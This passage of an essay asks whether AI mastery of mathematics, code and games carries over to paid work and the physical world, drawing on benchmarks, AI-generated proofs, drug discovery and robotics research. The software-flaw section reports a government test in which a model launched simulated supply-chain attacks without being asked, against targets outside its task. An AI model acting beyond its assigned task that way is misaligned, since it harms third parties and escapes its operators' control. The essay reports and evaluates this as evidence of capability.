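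*STRATAGEM* reports larger gains on harder problems. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 10 to 20 per cent, or three more correct answers out of 30, and it gained about 10 points on a programming test. The training rewarded winning, but it also rewarded reasoning that is useful in mathematics. GPT-4 read samples of the model's reasoning and gave higher marks for general techniques such as listing cases and calculating expected values. An earlier method that based rewards only on wins and losses had mixed results, losing 5 points on one mathematics competition and gaining about 18 on another mathematics test.

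In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison of training on games, mathematics and code. They trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested each copy on the same 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym.

| Training | Reasoning Gym score (per cent) |
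|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Programming | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

The advantage of game training over mathematics training is too small to rely on. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy of the model only once, and mathematics training did better when they allowed only short answers. The gain over the untrained model is more reliable, but some of it may come from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. The untrained model ran out of space on 23 per cent of its answers, compared with 7 per cent for the game-trained copy.

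The gains did not extend beyond puzzles. The game-trained copy scored 78.4 per cent on recent mathematics competitions, compared with 78.6 before training. Its score went from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software, and from 8.0 to 8.9 per cent on a related test, SWE-bench Pro. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

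Feng and colleagues did find that games helped with competition mathematics, but their model began at 10 per cent on AIME 2024, while the GlyphBench model began at 90. Game training may mainly teach an untrained model to reason at length, which a well-trained model already does. Lack of room for improvement can't explain the software results, though, because the model failed nine times in ten on those tasks.

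Taken at face value, the game experiments are weak evidence for the early-sign thesis. They show that skill learned on one formal task can transfer to another, which Hanson's strictest critics of general ability might not have expected, but they don't test any work that lacks a verifier. All the trained models are also far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models might transfer more, because they have more knowledge to connect a new skill to, or less, because they have already learned the easy general lessons.

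### Unfamiliar video games

Julian Togelius and colleagues think that success in formal domains is weak evidence of general ability, and they use video games as their example. According to NYU Tandon's summary of their argument, systems trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact situations they practised. Moving objects around the screen or changing their colours can make a trained system useless. They think AI has mastered programming through heavy practice, which in the formula means a high u and no particular change in g. They argue that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world, which is much less predictable.

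After Xie and colleagues trained a model on Snake and rotation tasks, its total score on seven Atari games it had not practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. But most of the increase came from Ms. Pacman. The model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0, and its score in Pong did not improve.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested leading models on Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and prepares for later dangers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4 per cent of the maximum reward when it received the game as a grid of text symbols, 3.7 per cent when it received images and 0.3 per cent when it received the game's own text descriptions. Much of its apparent skill therefore depended on how people presented the game. This supports Togelius and colleagues' complaint that language models rely on elaborate software built around them.

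The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4 per cent in a single trial with the symbol grid and software that organised its memory, while the best average for GPT-5.6 Sol with similar help was 15.8 per cent. One trial is weak evidence, and Craftax has been public since 2024, so the models' training data may have included material about it. Still, together with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the trial suggests that models are quickly getting better at unfamiliar games.

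It is also doubtful that results from video games carry over to real-world work. NYU Tandon's summary attributes language models' weakness at new video games to their training data, which is text rather than sequences of game states and actions. If so, a new video game is unusually hard for them, and much office work is unusually easy, because people have written about it at length. A model could draft a decent contract and still play a new platform game very badly. I count the argument from games as moderate evidence against a single general factor, and weak evidence about paid work.

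### Whole pieces of paid work

Tests on paid work avoid the main weakness of the transfer experiments because people judge the results. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The tasks come with instructions, context and reference files, and take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. The main measure is how often graders prefer the model's work to a professional's. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9 per cent in December 2025.

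Models have improved since then, but the later scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) compares models with each other on the 220 GDPval tasks OpenAI has published. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 150 rating points higher than GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025, which implies that it would win about 70 per cent of direct comparisons. This shows progress on office tasks within two months, but it doesn't measure how Claude Opus 4.6 compares with people.

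The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. According to Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. An AI agent has to complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

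The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 16.1 per cent, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with professionals but give very different impressions, probably in part because they test different kinds of work. Many of the Index's freelance projects require the agent to use specialised design software and to judge whether a building looks right or a soundtrack fits. Practice with text and code may help little with either.

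The all-or-nothing scoring also affects the automation rate. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the client rejects it if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 83 per cent of the time would complete about 2.4 per cent of projects, and one that gets each step right 91 per cent of the time would complete about 15 per cent. Real projects are not this tidy, but an agent with a low automation rate can still be fairly skilled at the individual steps, and a modest improvement in that skill can raise the rate a lot.

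These scores put a rough limit on how much skill transfers from mathematics to freelance work. The automation rate rose by 13.6 points while AI nearly exhausted the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Mathematics practice can account for at most that rise, unless other training made the models worse at freelance work. Larger models, better software around them and direct practice on similar projects presumably account for some of it too. This favours Hanson, but only slightly, over the strong form of the early-sign thesis, in which mastery of mathematics brings mastery of everything else. A rate that grows sixfold in nine months could be high quite soon, which is why the advantage is slight.

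Hanson's argument also requires other kinds of work to improve slowly, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 job tasks. They found little evidence that AI improves in sudden jumps on small groups of tasks, and considerable evidence that it improves gradually on many tasks at once. A rising general factor would produce this pattern, but so would training models on a wide range of tasks. The study also included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

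Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Someone has already defined the project, collected the files and written the brief. Architects and lawyers spend part of the week doing this preparation themselves, often for a client whose requirements keep changing.

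## When results from a formal domain matter outside it

An AI confined to a formal domain cannot act on anything outside its problems, but people can use its results elsewhere. A mathematician may cite its theorem, a chemist may start from its protein structure, or an engineer may install its code. These results can change the work done in other fields even if the system has no skills outside its own domain. For example, a faster program is useful even if the system that wrote it can't draft a letter.

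How much a formal domain's output affects the world depends largely on how many things already rely on that kind of output. Banks run on software, for example, but hardly anything outside mathematics uses theorems about prime numbers. The effect also depends on how many steps of experiment, approval or construction remain before anyone can use the output. Mathematics, algorithms, protein structures and software differ a great deal in both respects.

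### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them every day. A prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example because the speed at some point becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had proved that it can. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing would have cost roughly $6 million to $10 million.

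The proof covers a fluid that an outside force is pushing. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that the version without such a force is still open.

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version in Lean. Mathematicians generally accept the theorem because the Lean code ran as expected. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean versions of intermediate results often assume stronger conditions than the versions in the paper, so the code doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led that study, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

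On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The company estimated that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot.

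Verification of these manuscripts is much patchier. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained an argument with a wrong sign and the other two had reused that argument. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean.

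These results have already had a large impact on mathematics. Researchers are spending their time checking and interpreting the manuscripts, and the prominent mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field. It is hard to find anyone outside mathematics who does anything differently because of the results.

One reason is that many of the theorems confirm what people outside mathematics already assumed. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls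 the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. He thinks a proof of the other half, which might help explain how quarks bind together, is probably a long way off.

Even the existence proof is disputed. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said it was satisfied, but also that it did not fully understand the 1,147-page argument. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem is untrue, and that OpenAI's accompanying claims about the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leave out essential physics.

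The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much better supported, but it won't change online banking or encryption, as International Business Times notes. Much of today's encryption is secure because nobody has a practical way to factor very large numbers, and knowing the hypothesis is true doesn't provide one.

### Whether a proof is the main product

A proof can also have little impact because it doesn't explain much. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on Navier–Stokes, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. But several mathematicians found OpenAI's paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

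David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that this problem comes from treating theorems as the product of mathematics. He describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later adopted those definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. Bessis then used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. He thinks mathematicians reward proofs and undervalue the concepts that make proofs possible.

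Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the equations of physics, makes a similar argument from the history of algebra in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Niels Abel proved that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra and spread into the sciences. Klainerman adds that physicists and engineers use mathematical concepts, equations and methods but seldom care about the exact statement of a theorem, much less its proof.

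Klainerman applies this to Navier–Stokes. The flows in OpenAI's proof are extremely complicated, and he considers them highly unphysical. He also thinks they are probably unstable, so that the slightest disturbance would destroy them, although nobody has shown this yet. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but a few exceptional starting conditions. Answering that would be a first step towards understanding real fluids, but he says it is far beyond both people and AI at present.

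If Klainerman is right, the small effect of this autumn's proofs outside mathematics is weak evidence about how capable the systems are. Human proofs rarely changed engineering directly either. Mathematics influenced other fields mostly through its concepts and methods, which spread slowly.

His doubt that AI can invent such concepts is less well supported. Many of the latest results in the theory of computation appear to use a common framework built on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* describes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems. Creating such tools would be closer to what Galois did, but it will take years to see whether others find the framework useful.

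The main reply to Bessis and Klainerman is that people can use a correct result without understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim gives an example in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem about the shapes that equations define. Kim said the proof had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, though he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Nobody had yet independently checked the proof, so he was also relying on a result that might be wrong.

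A Lean version of a proof removes most of that risk. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs that checked Alpöge's code come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Alpöge told readers that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem now and study the argument later.

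So the reply holds for people who only need to know that a statement is true, most of whom are other mathematicians. An aircraft designer needs a better method for predicting turbulence, and a proof that some strange flow exists doesn't provide one. The reply is much stronger for outputs that do something by themselves, such as programs.

### From a theorem about algorithms to a working program

Computers constantly multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), especially when they train and run AI models. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method whose work grows as about n^2.81, and mathematicians have since lowered the exponent further. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that methods exist with exponents as close to 2.25 as anyone likes. On 24 November, it published a second claim, that no exponent below 2.25 is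 possible.

The claims are not settled. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best possible exponent is 2, which would contradict OpenAI's claim. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean code for the November result covers only calculations without division, while the paper also allows division.

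Even if both results hold, they won't make existing computers faster. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* makes this point about chatbots in particular. An exponent describes how work grows as matrices get larger. It doesn't include fixed overhead, so a method with a lower exponent can be slower on every matrix anyone uses.

OpenAI's other November result, on the Fourier transform, shows how small the practical gain from a formal result can be. The transform splits a signal into its component frequencies and is used in mobile phones, radar and medical scanners. The standard fast method takes about n × log n operations for a signal with n samples, and OpenAI claims a method that takes about n × √(log n). With a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be at most 4.5 times faster. If each of its operations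 took five times as much work, it would be slower than the standard method. A great deal of equipment depends on Fourier transforms, but engineers still have to find a version of the new method that is faster on real chips.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, had fewer steps left before its results could be used outside the formal domain. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the model builds its next proposals on the best ones. The method needs a good evaluator for the same reasons that self-play needs exact rules, but the language model doesn't need to be retrained.

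AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous approach, Strassen's method applied twice, used 49, so the new method needs 2 per cent fewer multiplications for one small operation.

A less glamorous result had a larger practical effect. Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a short rule for deciding which machine should run each job in Google's data centres. A poor choice can leave a machine with spare memory but no free processors. They tested the rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then put it into use. By the company's own account, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources.

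AlphaEvolve also made one heavily used piece of code for Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, because that code accounted for a small part of it. Both savings are Google's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

Google could use the scheduling rule quickly because it owned the machines, had a simulator to test on and needed nobody else's permission. Novikov and colleagues say that the rule also had an advantage over a neural network trained for the same job, because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it. People may happily use a theorem they don't understand, but they are more cautious about code that could bring down a data centre.

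### Protein structures and drugs

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. A 2020 contest compared predictions with structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

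Protein folding resembles a formal domain in that the question is fixed, but only an experiment can settle whether an answer is right. AlphaFold could learn without new experiments because it trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had collected in a public database over half a century. DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists routinely use to plan experiments. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

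The predictions quickly affected biology because laboratories already worked with protein structures. The effect on medicine is much slower, since most of the questions about a drug remain open after the structure is known. A structure can help a chemist design a molecule that sticks to a protein, but researchers still have to find out whether blocking that protein will cure the disease and whether the molecule will harm the liver. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, dates from 2021. In January 2026 its first clinical trials had not yet begun, and its head, Demis Hassabis, expected them to start by the end of the year.

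Other companies that use AI to design drugs have got further. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat a disease that scars the lungs. It used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule, though mainly with its own tools rather than AlphaFold. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres for those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI.

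A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues in Drug Discovery Today found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the historical average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is roughly the usual rate, though this figure comes from only about ten drugs. The results fit the idea that AI has become good at designing molecules that tend to be safe, but not yet much better at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

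Human work also comes before the AI's contribution, and it is easy to overlook. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

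If the group's account is right, Claude may still have contributed something important, but the time it spent is a poor measure of how long the discovery took. Other laboratories could not expect a similar result without similar data. The time an AI spends can mislead in mathematics too, since OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. But any model could read Balaban's papers, whereas much of a biology laboratory's knowledge is in its freezers and notebooks. The enzyme dispute therefore gives some reason to expect AI to solve old problems in mathematics faster than new ones in biology.

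### Flaws in software

Software is the formal domain most directly connected to the rest of the world, because banks, hospitals and power grids already run on it. A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended. Finding one is easy to verify, since an attempt to exploit a flaw usually either works or fails. An AI can therefore practise on copies of real programs, much as AlphaGo Zero practised on a simulated board, and apply the skill it gains to the programs people are using.

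A popular software component may run on millions of computers, so a single flaw can matter in all of them. An attacker who finds the flaw can use it without waiting for a clinical trial or building permit, or persuading a cautious manager to adopt anything. By contrast, the people who would have to live with a new drug or even a new scheduling rule can test it first.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests what leading models can do in this field. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other organisations rely on to reach those organisations. Nobody had asked either model to carry out an attack, and the targets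 were outside the task they had been given.

Those runs were entirely simulated, and the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The result shows a rapid gain in capability, but not how often a customer could get the public version to do the same, or how well it would do against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, but they have more to do after finding one. Someone has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve the change, and it can't switch the scanner off while patients need it. An attacker who finds the same flaw needs only one unpatched machine.

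Attackers also face limits, especially when they want to cause physical damage. Getting into a power company's office computers may not be enough to cut off electricity, because equipment differs from site to site, operators can take manual control, and some systems aren't connected to the internet. Stealing data or locking a hospital out of its records takes far less knowledge of the physical world, so skill at finding flaws is likely to have its largest effects in those kinds of attacks first.

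## Whether competence in the physical world requires a body

Physical sabotage is harder for an AI than stealing data, partly because a program has no body. Some philosophers and roboticists think the lack of a body matters far more than that. Their arguments mix three claims that need different evidence. One is that a system needs a body to learn concepts such as "heavy" or "fragile". Another is that a system without a body might learn to use these words correctly but could not understand them. The third and weakest is that a system needs a body only to act.

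An AI trained on text would give bad advice about physical things if learning about them required a body. If a body were needed only to act, the AI's advice could be excellent, and its physical effects would be limited by a shortage of robots or of people willing to follow the advice.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Moravec

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, when researchers there were trying to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory, thought a few million facts would be enough. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replies that the hard part was knowing which facts matter. His argument runs roughly as follows:

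1. Almost any fact can matter in some situation. People betting on a horse usually look at its age and past results, but the race may depend on whether the jockey has just had a fight with the owner.
2. A program that stores facts needs rules to pick out the relevant ones. It then needs more rules to recognise which situation it is in, and so on without end.
3. People avoid this regress because experience changes how a situation looks to them. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher notices the windows and ignores the chalk dust, without going through a list. Dreyfus calls this kind of skilled response "coping".
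4. What stands out to people depends on their needs, size, ways of moving and culture.
5. So a machine needs a detailed model of a body like ours before it can learn to act intelligently in our world.

Dreyfus's evidence was the failure of programs built for "micro-worlds", artificial settings with a few features that researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers expected to extend these programs to ordinary life, but every attempt failed. Notes from a lecture, Dreyfus (1998), *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, give an example about birthday presents. A program might need the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule is false for marbles and cookies. That exception has exceptions too, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

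Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, distrusted stored descriptions of the world. If a robot plans from an internal map, it goes wrong when somebody moves a chair. It doesn't need the map if it keeps checking its sensors. Brooks also thought higher intelligence had to be built on perception and movement, so he proposed to start with simple, insect-like robots and work up to more complex ones. Critics thought he rejected all internal models. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his reply that a robot can have "partial models of the world".

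Dreyfus thought Brooks's robots avoided the problem of relevance without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features their sensors could detect. Brooks's later humanoid robot, Cog, was supposed to acquire speech and hand-eye coordination. By Dreyfus's account, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

Another reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without using robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are much cheaper. AI coding agents now work in such environments, which supports this argument. But it doesn't show that skill with a database helps an agent deal with physical objects such as chairs.

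Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while arithmetic is a recent and awkward use of the brain. He imagined a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. Together they would do a trillion a second, a million times as many as a computer that did a million. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

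Moravec's argument is about how hard it is for machines to act in the physical world, a difficulty he expected to shrink. It does not imply that a machine needs a body to think. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected that a thousandfold increase in computing power would make reptile-like skill possible. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he added that computers could soon automate most information work and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people.

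### Language models as a test

Dreyfus's argument about endless rules applies to programs that look up facts. An essay he wrote with his brother Stuart (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) describes a rival tradition that modelled neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models belong to that tradition. They learn which facts are relevant in training, without anyone writing rules for it. This is closer to Dreyfus's teacher in the warm classroom than to Minsky's list of facts.

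Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, imagined a story in which a boy finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". He claimed that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" here means a playpen, because that requires knowing how big boxes and pens are. Current language models interpret the sentence correctly without having a body.

The claim that a learner needs a body to acquire physical concepts therefore looks false. It could still be true that someone with a body has to acquire them first, since people with bodies wrote the text that models learn from. Somebody had to lift boxes before anyone could write about their weight, but others can learn from what was written, just as people who are blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from conversation. If so, models should be worst at physical matters that people rarely write down, such as how hard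 to squeeze a ripe tomato.

If understanding a physical concept means handling new cases correctly, tests can measure it, and language models understand quite a lot, though unevenly. Klainerman ties understanding to the hunger, pain and fear that shape human thought, and argues that cameras, sensors and mechanical limbs would not give a machine these feelings. He may be right, but then a robot would lack understanding as much as a chatbot does. It is also unclear how this lack would limit a system's impact, since a model can help plan a water supply without ever having felt thirst. His point seems more persuasive about goals, because bodily needs influence which problems people think are worth solving.

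Dreyfus's conclusion implies that competence in the physical world requires only a model of a body, which he thought nobody could build. Language models seem to have learned a rough one from text. They can infer that a child won't reach the top shelf and that one person shouldn't carry a piano downstairs.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that describing a task is different from doing it. A language model can explain how to fold a pair of shorts. A robot folding them has to choose its next movement many times a second and correct itself when the cloth slips, and no written explanation includes the forces involved. OpenAI's 2019 robot hand for the Rubik's Cube shows the difference. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The algorithm could solve any scramble, but the hand completed the hardest ones only about one time in five.

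A system can learn a great deal about physical things from text, but to learn to handle them it needs practice or recordings of someone else's practice.

### From simulation to reality

OpenAI trained its robotic hand in a simulator. Real robots are slow and break things, so engineers would like to use the fast, parallel trials that worked so well for Go. But the simulator's physics is only approximately right. A controller can learn to exploit a simulated table with slightly too much friction, then drop objects when it works on a real one.

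One remedy is to randomise the simulator. Before each practice run, the software draws new values for properties such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the controller to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here θ stands for the controller's adjustable numbers, ξ for one set of physical properties, and p for the range of possibilities the engineers chose. R is the reward in one run, and E means the average over many draws. A controller that works across the whole range has a good chance of working in reality, because reality is like one more draw. Engineers have used this method very successfully to teach four-legged robots to walk.

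Training a robot across a range of simulated conditions fails when reality falls outside that range, or differs in a way that nobody thought to vary. Cloth, liquids and objects that press against each other are especially hard to simulate accurately. Widening the range can also make the robot worse at its actual job. Suppose a gentle grip lifts 95 per cent of light boxes but only 20 per cent of heavy ones, while a firm grip lifts 70 per cent of both because it crushes some. With equal numbers of light and heavy boxes in training, the gentle grip averages 57.5 per cent and the firm grip 70, so training favours the firm one. If the real warehouse contains only light boxes, the robot will lift 70 per cent of them when it could have lifted 95. A controller that can sense the weight as it lifts avoids this trade-off, but it is harder to train.

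A simulator can differ from the real world in appearance as well as physics. *LangForce* (2026) tested the opposite direction, training controllers on recordings of real robots and then running them in a simulator. A controller that saw only camera images, with no instructions, matched the recorded movements almost as closely as one that also received instructions (an error of 0.13 compared with 0.08). In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, it succeeded almost 0 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned shortcuts, such as linking a particular background to a particular movement. It may also have failed partly because it didn't know which task to do. Still, a small error on training data is weak evidence of how a robot will behave somewhere new.

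### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model. Developers take a model already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work, to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. They hope that what the model learned about dishes in general will help the robot handle a dish it has never encountered.

Robots can do chores to some extent in real homes that were absent from their model's training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that the company Physical Intelligence built and tested in three such homes. The company reports that the robots consistently succeeded in every home at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink.

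*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports much weaker results for the same model, which succeeded on average only 24 per cent of the time on benchmark tasks it had not trained on. Its successes included closing a microwave, and its failures included closing a laptop. This is compatible with the earlier result, which came from familiar kinds of chores in new homes, while the benchmark set new tasks. Even on tasks the model had trained on, its success rate ranged from 100 per cent for taking meat off a grill to 0 for putting a shape into a shape sorter, a toy for children of about one, the age in Moravec's comparison.

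*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several controllers on real robots. The four tasks were cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Controller | Familiar set-up | Unfamiliar objects in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | about 72 | about 58 |
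| ACT | 48 | 5 |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | about 13 | 6 to 7 |

π0 kept most of its skill with unfamiliar objects, and ACT lost nearly all of it. *GAE* (2025) blames such losses on training data with too little variety, which leads models to memorise particular movements.

Robots do better at simpler tasks. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025) reports success rates above 80 per cent at stacking bowls, putting blocks in a box and flipping towers, including with new objects and backgrounds. The developers had recorded 200 demonstrations for each task. Navigating an unfamiliar building is harder. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5 and 59.6 per cent on two tests of following directions in simulated buildings.

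A 58 per cent success rate would be quite useful if failures did no harm, because the robot would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 93 per cent of the time. But it can't retry with a dish it has broken, and somebody has to notice that an attempt failed.

These results count against the idea that machines can't learn physical skills, and also against Moravec's hope that computing power would be enough. Developers now have vastly more computing power than he had in 1991, but they have far fewer recordings of movement than of writing, and collecting more takes robots, rooms and time. That looks like a practical obstacle, and it could shrink quickly if better simulators or video of people at work can replace some of the recordings.

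### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An AI system that lacks physical skill may still be able to pass on what it knows to a person who can do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, a skill that could also be used in a biological attack. They received no guidance except on safety. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

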